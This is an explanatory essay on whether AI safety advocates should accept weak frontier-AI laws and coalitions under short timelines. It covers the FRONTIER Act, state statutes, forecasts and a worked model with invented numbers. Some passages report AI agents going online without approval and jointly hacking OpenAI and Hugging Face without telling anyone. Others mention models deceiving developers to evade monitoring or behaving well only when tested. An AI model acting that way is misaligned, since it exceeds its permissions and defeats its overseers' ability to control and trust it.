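# Whether and how AI safety advocates should engage with imperfect regulation and coalitions under short timelines

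## The advocates, the laws and the dispute

AI safety advocates are people and groups who seek public rules mainly to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as an engineered pandemic, a crippling cyberattack or the loss of human control over AI systems. Many of them have short timelines, meaning they think AI able to transform or endanger society will probably arrive within a few years. Legislatures seldom offer the rules these advocates would write. Instead, advocates face weak laws that even supporters think fall well short of what the risk requires, and potential allies who want AI restrained for other reasons. The movement is divided, especially in the United States, over whether to accept, reshape or refuse these laws and alliances.

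On 23 July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. It would be the first federal statute for overseeing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In exchange, it would override closely related state laws, including those California, New York and Illinois had already passed.

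People who agreed about the danger were divided over the FRONTIER Act. In *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called it by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objected that states would lose their powers at once, while the private auditors meant to check the companies would take years to appear. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, Democratic co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam called the situation a four-alarm fire. He conceded that the bill was imperfect but backed it because it could pass.

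### Who the advocates are

Some advocates, including the group Encode, work for oversight of AI companies while those companies continue developing AI. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said the July bill was meaningfully better than a June draft but that important issues remained. Lori Trahan's office published his comment in a collection of quotations it had chosen, so the collection indicates who liked the bill but is weak evidence of how many did.

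ARI is a nonprofit led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson. Its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* lists six minimum conditions for a federal law. Developers must not write the safety standards alone, and the government must have the final say on them and enforce them. Frontier models must pass testing before release. There must be a clear procedure for restricting or pausing a dangerous model. Independent assessors must verify compliance, with the government doing that job until a private market matures. Any override of state law must be narrow and come only with a federal law that meets the other five conditions. These conditions go well beyond audits and incident reports, and requiring a model to pass a test before the public can use it is close to licensing.

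The Institute for Law & AI supplies much of the legal argument for acting early. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that AI may raise extremely serious national security problems within ten years, possibly within two, and that these may require serious regulation that only the federal government could carry out. Bullock concludes that agencies should start building the necessary staff and expertise now, even under a law that does little at first, because they cannot acquire them in days or months.

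Other groups want development itself to stop. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* states the group's goal as a global halt to frontier development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. The group organises protests, recruits volunteers and lobbies politicians, and reports having spent under $600,000 over three years across more than 15 countries. Its proposed treaty, as published in PauseAI (2024), would create an international agency that could approve or refuse large training runs. PauseAI Global (2026) stresses that it wants a pause until binding international standards exist, not a permanent end to AI development.

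ControlAI seeks a global prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Since mid-2025 it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff. It does not support policies that leave the risk of extinction unaddressed. It is debatable whether this rules out a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which counts a model's escape from its developer's control as a catastrophic risk but would not prohibit building superintelligence.

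The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reached a similar position through technical work. For most of its two decades it studied alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers intend. MIRI's *Research* explains that in 2024 the institute judged this work extremely unlikely to succeed in time and turned to policy. It now tries to halt the development of increasingly general models. In November 2025 its governance team drafted an example of an international agreement. The agreement, condensed in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), would stop dangerous advances while leaving current, safe applications in use.

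In September 2026 the main legislative sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois statutes called coordinated pacing of frontier development likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They asked the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify, because they expected AI to move faster than governments. Their statutes are modest, and none imposes such a pace. A person's votes and endorsements are therefore weak evidence of how large that person thinks the danger is.

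### What a law can require

Most frontier AI bills use the same few tools, and the FRONTIER Act uses nearly all of them. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their duties increase with their revenue and AI spending.

A safety framework is a company's written plan for managing catastrophic risk. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer would have to publish and follow such a plan. The plan would have to describe the thresholds at which the developer treats a capability as dangerous, how it tests models against them, how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Published plans can still lack detail. Bullock cites xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies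 with California's law with a framework that describes its practices only briefly and in general terms. The federal bill would let regulators set minimum contents for these plans.

A model card covers a single model and is released with it. It describes the model's abilities and limits, intended uses, and the results of the company's risk assessments. The bill calls this document a transparency report.

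A developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the government within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that it had occurred. The category covers outsiders gaining access to a model's weights, loss of control over a model, catastrophic harm, and a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

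The word "audit" covers two different jobs. In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether the company kept the commitments in its framework, so a company with a weak framework can still pass. In an adequacy assessment, the outsider judges whether the framework is good enough. The bill would require compliance audits of large developers and continuing adequacy assessments of the very largest, by private organisations holding a government licence. Their benchmark would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which requires a lot of judgement. Bullock expects auditors to compete to be the least demanding if companies pay for their own audits and no regulator sets the terms.

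An emergency shutdown power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate proposal described in Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), would require developers to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down their models, without which an order to stop might achieve little.

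Advocates usually call frameworks, model cards and incident reports weak because the developer still decides whether a dangerous model goes ahead, and everyone else only learns of the decision. Audits are stronger when the auditor judges adequacy and a regulator can act on the finding. The shutdown power is stronger still because it lets an official decide, but development continues until that official steps in. An official who doubts the risks may not use the power. Bullock, writing about the June draft, noted that Howard Lutnick, then Commerce Secretary, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

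A strong law, as used here, is one that could stop or substantially change dangerous development. Under licensing, for example, nobody may train or release a model without approval. The Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act goes further. According to Bernie Sanders's office, it would prohibit superintelligence outright and pause advanced development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place.

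### States, Congress and preemption

Both the states and Congress can regulate AI companies. A federal statute can displace state law on the same matter, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can also create federal duties and leave state law alone, as some advocates want. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the test of a federal framework should be whether it improves oversight, and that one bill need not settle the whole division of authority between the states and the federal government. But supporters of federal rules in Congress have often insisted on preemption in return.

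States have moved first. The California, New York and Illinois statutes are mainly transparency laws, under which developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents but can choose their own safeguards. States pass such laws far more readily than Congress does, but they have fewer resources to carry them out. Bullock notes that Illinois's law calls for auditors with "demonstrated competence" but gives no agency explicit authority to define that. A federal department could write detailed rules and license the auditors, but it is less certain that it would do so well. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the July bill would produce an unprepared and underpowered office, with fewer resources than the June draft had promised.

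The president has also tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that a December 2025 executive order cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor an agency can erase a state law in this way.

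Preemption clauses differ in breadth, in duration and in whether they allow stricter state laws. The June draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill was narrower, covering only transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports, but it had no end date. Both would have made the federal rule a ceiling that states could not exceed. A federal floor, by contrast, overrides only weaker state laws. In November Trahan published an outline that changed the bill's ceiling to a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she had not released the full text by the end of that month.

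### Three questions and three answers

Disputes over such bills tend to run three questions together, and an advocate can answer each of them separately.

Whether to support a flawed law depends on how it compares with the laws that would probably be in force, over the period that matters, if the proposal failed. Bullock, for example, thought the June draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that passing it unchanged would do net harm because it would restrict the states so broadly.

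Advocates have to decide whether to work with people who share only some of their aims. In May 2026 the Tech Oversight Project (2026) published a letter from a coalition of advocacy groups urging Trahan to reject any deal that preempted state AI laws. Joining such a coalition commits a group to one position on one issue. Even people who make the same general demand can agree on little else. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* describes a September conference at which Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump, both called for restrictions on AI, but Sanders wanted a treaty with China and Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI. Some company heads have also asked for a slower pace. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* lists Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, among those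 calling for a slowdown.

Public statements about a bill are a matter of candour and tactics, and need not follow from a vote on it. Subramanyam endorsed the FRONTIER Act but called it only a first step in the same statement. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts pressing Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation, then in July credited the sponsors with fixing some of what it had criticised.

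Advocates give three broad answers on the law itself. One is to accept the law that is available. Its supporters argue that chances to legislate are rare and short, and that an enacted law provides an office, a flow of information and legal powers that a later Congress can extend. Scott Peters, another Democratic co-sponsor, warned in the statement from Jay Obernolte's office that the window for getting AI policy right was closing.

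Another approach is to engage in order to amend. The sponsors spent seven weeks in June and July revising their text and narrowed its preemption. Public Knowledge, a technology policy group that had opposed the draft, came to back the bill, according to the sponsors' account in Capitol Releases. Encode and Bullock both praised the new version while asking for further changes. Advocates who take this approach need sponsors who want their support, and they need to be able to withhold it. ARI sets a limit on such engagement, holding that a federal proposal that doesn't meet ARI's minimum conditions must not preempt any state law on frontier AI.

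The remaining answer is to hold out for strong measures. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* argues that policies which do not directly target superintelligence will predictably fail to address the worst risks. MIRI adds a technical reason to doubt laws that rely on testing, which is that evaluators can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. Those who want a halt disagree about partial measures. PauseAI listed criminal liability for developers and a ban on training with copyrighted material as useful ways to slow AI development, and urged individual countries to pause without waiting for a treaty. ControlAI opposes even a moratorium on new American data centres, arguing that it would not stop companies from building superintelligence.

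## What short timelines change

Bullock's case for building up agencies early and ControlAI's case against partial measures both depend on how much time is left. A timeline here is a set of probabilities for when AI will reach some milestone. People with short timelines think transformative or dangerous AI is more likely than not within a few years. Someone who puts that chance at one in five doesn't have short timelines, but may still think the matter urgent.

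The blogger Zvi points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who talk about timelines often have different milestones in mind. AI that could replace a company's research staff might come years before AI that could do every job, so two forecasts can be far apart without contradicting each other.

### How soon, and on what evidence

The most widely quoted measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve relating a task's length, measured by the time people need, to a model's chance of completing it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which that chance is one half. The figure describes the difficulty of tasks the model can complete, not how long it can work unattended.

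In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new and harder set of tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they would grow tenfold in a year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could still shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is the more useful number for comparing AI progress with the speed of a legislature.

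Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained and usually have answers a computer can check. Models are compared with people new to the project rather than employees who know it well. Models did worse where the work called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

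METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up AI research. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check much of this themselves.

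The report nevertheless moved forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tracks a milestone it calls the superhuman AI researcher. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all the group's forecasters now expected this in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, then the group's most bullish member, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

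Forecasts that change this quickly can presumably change back. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, based on about three months of new evidence. Zvi thought the November revisions went in the right direction but that some people were overreacting, and he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half.

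In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) described a larger change of mind. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Patel draws on the example of mathematics, where AI has solved famous problems without showing much talent for inventing new theories. That is a limitation in mathematics, because the theories are much of the point. AI companies mostly care whether a training method works, so Patel expects persistent trial and error to succeed even more in AI development.

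Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) put the question to Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at 10 to 20% over three years, and his median estimate for full automation was 2040. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself quickly without more computing power. Erdil thinks the evidence that it can is too thin to justify high confidence.

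Forecasters who expected slow progress have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated it most, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to treat late dates for full automation with some caution, though forecasters who underestimated those 18 months could still be right about when it will come.

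The best grounds for doubting the shortest forecasts come from AI's performance on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the well-known curves showing the length of tasks AI can complete with data OpenAI and Google had released on how their own staff use AI. The tasks AI could complete at these companies were much shorter than the curves implied, and at OpenAI the gap widened between June and October. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's index of AI benchmarks.

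### How long a law takes

Legislation moves on a different scale. The dates below are for three laws that cover frontier AI.

| Law | Proposal | Final approval | Duties begin | Fines possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
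| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

California looks quicker than it was because its legislators had already spent most of 2024 on SB 1047, a more demanding bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. Counting from that bill's introduction in February 2024, the state took nearly two years to put a frontier AI law into force. When New York's legislators introduced the RAISE Act, the best AI systems had a time horizon of about an hour, as measured by METR. The figure is now 27 hours, although METR has changed its tasks in between, and the act's duties don't begin for several more weeks.

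A law that gives regulators the power to fine companies can also take years to result in a fine. The European Commission proposed the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, in January 2012. Legislators adopted it in April 2016, and it began to apply in May 2018. France's regulator imposed the first large penalty, €50 million on Google, in January 2019, seven years after the proposal.

Bills that have not passed expire when a Congress ends, and the current one ends on 3 January 2027. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and start the legislative process over.

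Using a power that already exists in law is much faster than passing a new law. Once the FRONTIER Act was in force, its shutdown power could be used without waiting for Congress to legislate. Legislators can also add new subjects to a bill already in progress. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. Advocates who had waited for a proposal specifically about frontier AI would have missed the chance to influence those rules.

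### Two opposite conclusions

Short timelines lead some advocates to accept whatever regulation can become binding in time. If AI becomes dangerous in 2028, a licensing system that takes five years to set up won't be ready, while a duty to report incidents could already be in force. Even a poor law might help officials detect the theft of a model, or learn of a loss of control early enough to respond.

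*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, turns Bullock's case for building up agencies early into a programme of reporting duties, whistleblower protection, testing capacity and legal definitions that officials can update. All of this would be in place before anyone knows which strict rules will be necessary. The measures are designed to cost companies almost nothing, but they would also do little to make AI safer until somebody used the capacity they create. An office that opens in 2028 could help in a 2031 crisis but not in a 2027 one, so the argument is strongest for timelines of several years rather than the very shortest ones.

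Some advocates think the danger is so large that only strong measures matter now. Kokotajlo told Patel that humans will probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. Zvi has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, and concludes that the world needs more time. On this view, incident reports would not slow the companies down, and a campaign for published safety plans would use up scarce months without changing the outcome.

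A short timeline also limits the time available to pass the strong law. An enforceable halt faces more opposition than a reporting rule and needs more administrative machinery, and an international one needs the cooperation of other governments. Those who hold out for a halt must therefore believe that politics can move much faster than usual. It sometimes does. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

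Both camps face what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the evidence dilemma. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed. Zvi considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also if it has no fallback should the crucial events come later. An advocate who accepts this test has to weigh several possible dates when choosing a strategy.

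### An example with invented numbers

A small model shows how that weighing works. All of its numbers are invented.

Suppose a weak law would take effect after one year and cut the risk of catastrophe by w = 2 percentage points if dangerous AI arrived while it was in force. A strong law could take effect after four years, replacing any weak law, and would cut the risk by s = 20 points. If advocates refuse the weak law, the strong law has a p0 = 30% chance of passing, and no law reduces the risk in the meantime. If they accept the weak law, the strong law's chance falls to p1 = 20%. This fall is a form of entrenchment, in which a weak law makes a stronger one less likely or delays it. The opposite, a stepping-stone effect, would make p1 larger than p0.

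Let Q1 be the chance that AI arrives between years one and four, and Q2 the chance that it arrives later. AI that arrives in the first year beats both laws, so that case drops out. The gain from accepting the weak law, in percentage points of risk avoided, is

Gain = Q1·w + Q2·[(p1 − p0)·s + (1 − p1)·w]

Between years one and four, only the weak law can be in force, and it contributes w. After year four, having accepted the weak law lowers the chance that the strong law is in force, which contributes (p1 − p0)·s. But if the strong law never passes, the weak one remains in force, which contributes (1 − p1)·w. With these numbers, the bracket equals −2 + 1.6, or −0.4 points.

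The last input is a distribution of AI arrival dates. The simplest is exponential, which means that as long as AI has not arrived, the chance that it arrives in the next month stays the same. The mean wait then determines the whole distribution.

| Mean wait for dangerous AI | Q1 | Q2 | Gain from accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14% | under 0.1% | +0.27 |
| 2 years | 47% | 14% | +0.89 |
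| 5 years | 37% | 45% | +0.56 |
| 20 years | 13% | 82% | −0.06 |

The gain is largest at two years. It is smaller at six months because there is an 86% chance that AI arrives before even the weak law binds. At 20 years, the strong law would probably have time to matter, and the lost chance of passing it slightly outweighs the weak law's entire benefit.

Real forecasts fit this range fairly well. A mean of 20 years implies a median of about 14 and a 14% chance of arrival within three, which is close to Erdil's forecasts for two somewhat different milestones. Kokotajlo gives a better than even chance of arrival before 2029, which corresponds to a mean of three years or less. At three years the gain is +0.80. On these numbers, accepting the law is the better choice under Kokotajlo's dates and a toss-up under Erdil's.

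The result depends much more on w. An advocate who thinks published plans and incident reports prevent no catastrophes would set w to zero, which lowers the gain from +0.56 to −0.90 with a five-year mean. Two people who agree on every date and political probability can therefore still disagree about whether to accept the weak law, because one of them believes it does a little good. To be worth accepting in this example, the law must cut risk by about 0.5 points if the mean is two years, 1.2 points if it is five, and 2.1 points if it is 20.

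Entrenchment matters too, but much less when time is short. With a mean timeline of two years, the weak law is worth having even if it destroys every chance of the strong one, with a gain of +0.40. With a mean of five years, accepting the weak law becomes a mistake if the strong law's chance of passing falls below about 13%. If the weak law is a stepping stone that raises that chance to 40%, the gain is +2.2 at five years and +2.9 at 20. People with the shortest timelines should therefore argue mostly about whether the weak law does anything, while people who expect a decade or more should argue about how it affects later laws.

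The model leaves out advocates' limited time. If they could instead use the months spent on the weak law to raise the strong law's chance of passing on its own from 30% to 35%, that alone would cut the gain at a five-year mean from +0.56 to +0.11. The model also assumes that no other law is in force. If a federal bill would override useful state laws, w has to be the difference between the two, which may be negative. The model holds the arrival date fixed, although the purpose of a halt is to change it. It also leaves out the information that a weak law could produce. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that groups like METR get access to a company only on the company's terms. A law that compelled disclosure could give Congress the evidence it says it lacks, and so make a stronger law more likely.

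### Policy windows and the shocks of 2026

The assumption that a strong law needs four years is also open to challenge. A policy window is a limited period in which a measure that was politically impossible can pass. The political scientist John Kingdon described such windows in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). They open when a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and a favourable political mood coincide, often after a crisis or a change of government. They close when the event fades, when the people in office change, when nobody has a proposal ready, or when politicians feel they have dealt with the problem. Anyone backing a weak law should worry about the last of these, because passing the law may close the window.

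Several shocks in 2026 tested how far Congress would move. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies disclosed that AI agents had gone onto the internet without permission and done things nobody had approved. In the most serious case, in July, groups of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and did not alert any human. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to superintelligence. Texas Public Radio credits Coxon with intensifying the debate and prompting several company heads to call for a slowdown.

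Within a week, leaders of both parties had taken up the subject, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said he and President Trump were summoning AI executives to the White House. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was still working on a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but they had not published a text. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal had a bill to have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. In the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, also from opposite parties, wanted to require a kill switch in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

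The strongest proposal came on 23 September, 15 days after Coxon resigned, when Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed their ban on superintelligence (the date is from the reading list to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*). But the FRONTIER Act, which includes its own shutdown power, dates from July, so Coxon cannot have inspired all of these proposals. The resignation seems to have drawn attention to ideas that already had sponsors, and made it easier to propose one that went much further.

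It didn't produce the votes. Trump called the issue a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves and ruled out a moratorium because the United States would lose its lead over China. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no solution that would get a vote. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch on 15 September.

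The following day John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, planned to ask the Senate to pass a kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. The companies, not the government, would control the switch. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Kennedy chose this route because an ordinary AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections, and probably also in the lame-duck session between the elections and the new Congress. The shocks had made a mandatory off switch respectable among Republicans, but the version that looked able to pass was mild.

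Advocates can reasonably expect more shocks. Companies are giving more work to more capable agents, and 2026 produced several alarms in a few months. It is much harder to predict when the next one will come or which remedy people will support afterwards. Runaway agents made kill switches popular. A leak of stolen model weights would probably build more support for security rules, and a cyberattack by a foreign government might strengthen the case for racing ahead. A shock frightening enough to get a strong law passed might also be the catastrophe the law was meant to prevent.

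Advocates who expect a crisis still have to decide whether to accept a weak law in the meantime. That depends partly on whether Congress, when the crisis comes, would build on the weak law or point to it as proof that it had already acted. Suppose, in the invented example, that a crisis let the strong law bind after two years instead of four. With a five-year mean wait, the gain from accepting the weak law drops from +0.56 to +0.03, because the weak law has less time to be useful. The +0.03 applies if the weak law still makes the strong law less likely during the crisis. If a frightened Congress would set the weak law aside, so that the strong law's chance is 30% either way, the gain rises to +1.2.

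Drafting bills and finding sponsors in both parties is useful preparation either way, since the chance to pass a law can disappear before anyone has written one, but it cannot fix bad timing. METR's findings on Anthropic did more than any other evidence to shorten forecasts that autumn, but they were published on 5 November, two days after the midterms, when the news was mostly about the election results.

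## Whether a flawed law is better than the likely alternative

Advocates seldom know when the next crisis will come, but they can learn a good deal about the current bill and the officials who will decide on it. If the bill fails, the alternative could be a better law a year later, a worse one, or no new law.

### The bird in the hand

In June 2025, New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, and Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, is sceptical of most AI regulation but wants laws against catastrophic risk. He was puzzled that writers who shared this view kept opposing bills meant to provide them. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (Salib, 2025) responds to three of these writers: Kevin Frazier, who had opposed the RAISE Act, and Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who had criticised California's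 SB 1047 and wanted Congress to override state AI safety laws altogether.

Salib argues that the usual objections would apply to any law. Frazier had objected that the RAISE Act's fines might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, that the state attorney general had few resources and might use them badly, that words such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were ambiguous, and that there might be too few independent auditors. Salib accepts much of this but replies that every regulator has a limited budget, every fine hurts a small company more than a big one, and every statute has some vague terms. Vague standards even have an advantage in AI, because nobody yet knows the best precautions. On this reasoning, such an objection counts against a bill only if some other available bill would do better on the same point.

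He also thought the two bills did fairly well on these points. Both applied only to companies spending over $100 million on training, ruled out private lawsuits and capped penalties. Salib added that neither bill imposed any particular safeguard. That was not quite true of SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

The argument also depends on there being no better bill on offer. Salib asked the critics to describe a better law and give some reason to expect it from Congress. The Trump administration openly opposed AI safety regulation, and the proposed ban on state laws came with no federal safety rules to replace them. Since most AI bills are badly drafted, he expected a randomly chosen bill from Congress to be worse than the RAISE Act.

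This is the weakest step, because a bill's content affects its chance of passing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, found that the most demanding state bills on frontier AI failed while modest ones close to industry practice became law. The bill that follows a failure is therefore likely to be weaker, which is an improvement for someone who wants light regulation, as Salib's three critics do, but a setback for someone who wants strong regulation.

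Finally, waiting is risky. Salib pointed out that language models had gone from useless curiosities to elite programmers in about four years, the length of Trump's term. Passing a state law left most options open, because Congress could still override badly written state laws if they multiplied. He concluded that anyone worried about catastrophic risk should support the bill.

The argument works only on people who already want some law. Someone who prefers no law to a mediocre one can accept most of the argument and still oppose the bill.

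### What the critics can answer

Ball and Rozenshtein's strongest objection, made in 2024, is that one state's attitude to AI risk "may not be representative of the country as a whole", although its law would bind companies that serve the whole country. Salib's reply that a single state law cannot create a patchwork answers the worry about conflicting rules, but a lone California statute still makes policy for people who can't vote in California. A better answer is that Congress can displace such a statute whenever it wants to.

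Ball also made objections specific to SB 1047. In his newsletter in February 2024, he argued that the bill's original text would in effect stop companies from releasing their most powerful models openly, because they would be responsible for what other people did with the models. Legislators can fix a specific problem like this. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, later amended it so that anyone who spent at least $10 million modifying a model became responsible for the result.

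Some of the predictions on both sides can now be checked. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban on state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI laws by October 2026. New York and Illinois copied much of California's text, as Salib thought states might. He was too pessimistic about Congress in one respect, since a bipartisan safety bill appeared within about a year. But Congress hadn't passed it by early December 2026, so anyone who had held out for a federal law instead of a state one would have had neither by then.

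Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the California members of Congress who urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local in September 2026 that they did not regret doing so. Khanna still thought the federal government should do the regulating.

### Endorsing a bill and campaigning for it

Supporting a bill can mean issuing a statement or working on it for a year, and advocates who want a halt have good reason to treat these differently.

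Even if only a halt would be enough, a weak law can do a little good. Mandatory safety tests might catch a dangerous model, although a model capable enough to be dangerous may also recognise a test and behave well during it. The law would probably help more by making information public. If companies have to publish test results and report incidents, and employees can speak up without losing their jobs, the public is more likely to hear about alarming behaviour while there is still time to act. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, defends California's SB 53 on similar grounds, arguing that it can generate evidence that later policy will need. Ball was one of the study's advisers, which does not mean he agreed with all of it.

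Endorsing a flawed bill takes almost no resources. It draws support away from a stronger bill only if the two are competing, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act had a stronger rival in its own legislature. A group that wants a global halt may confuse a few followers by endorsing a law that requires published safety plans, but it can explain its reasons in a paragraph. Campaigning for the flawed bill, however, takes staff time, money and favours from legislators that the group could use to pursue a stronger law instead.

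The right choice therefore depends on the organisation. Encode co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53 and knows the California legislature well, so a month of its work on a state bill may change the text. A protest group with no lobbyist in Sacramento would probably change nothing in the same time, so it would do better to sign a letter and return to its own work.

### When refusing half a loaf brings a better offer

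John Gilmour's *Strategic Disagreement* (1995) explains why politicians sometimes reject compromises that they would prefer to the existing law. Sometimes they expect a better deal later, for example after an election. Sometimes they fear that a partial measure will satisfy the public and remove the pressure for a full one. They may also value the disagreement itself, because it keeps their supporters loyal and shows voters how the parties differ.

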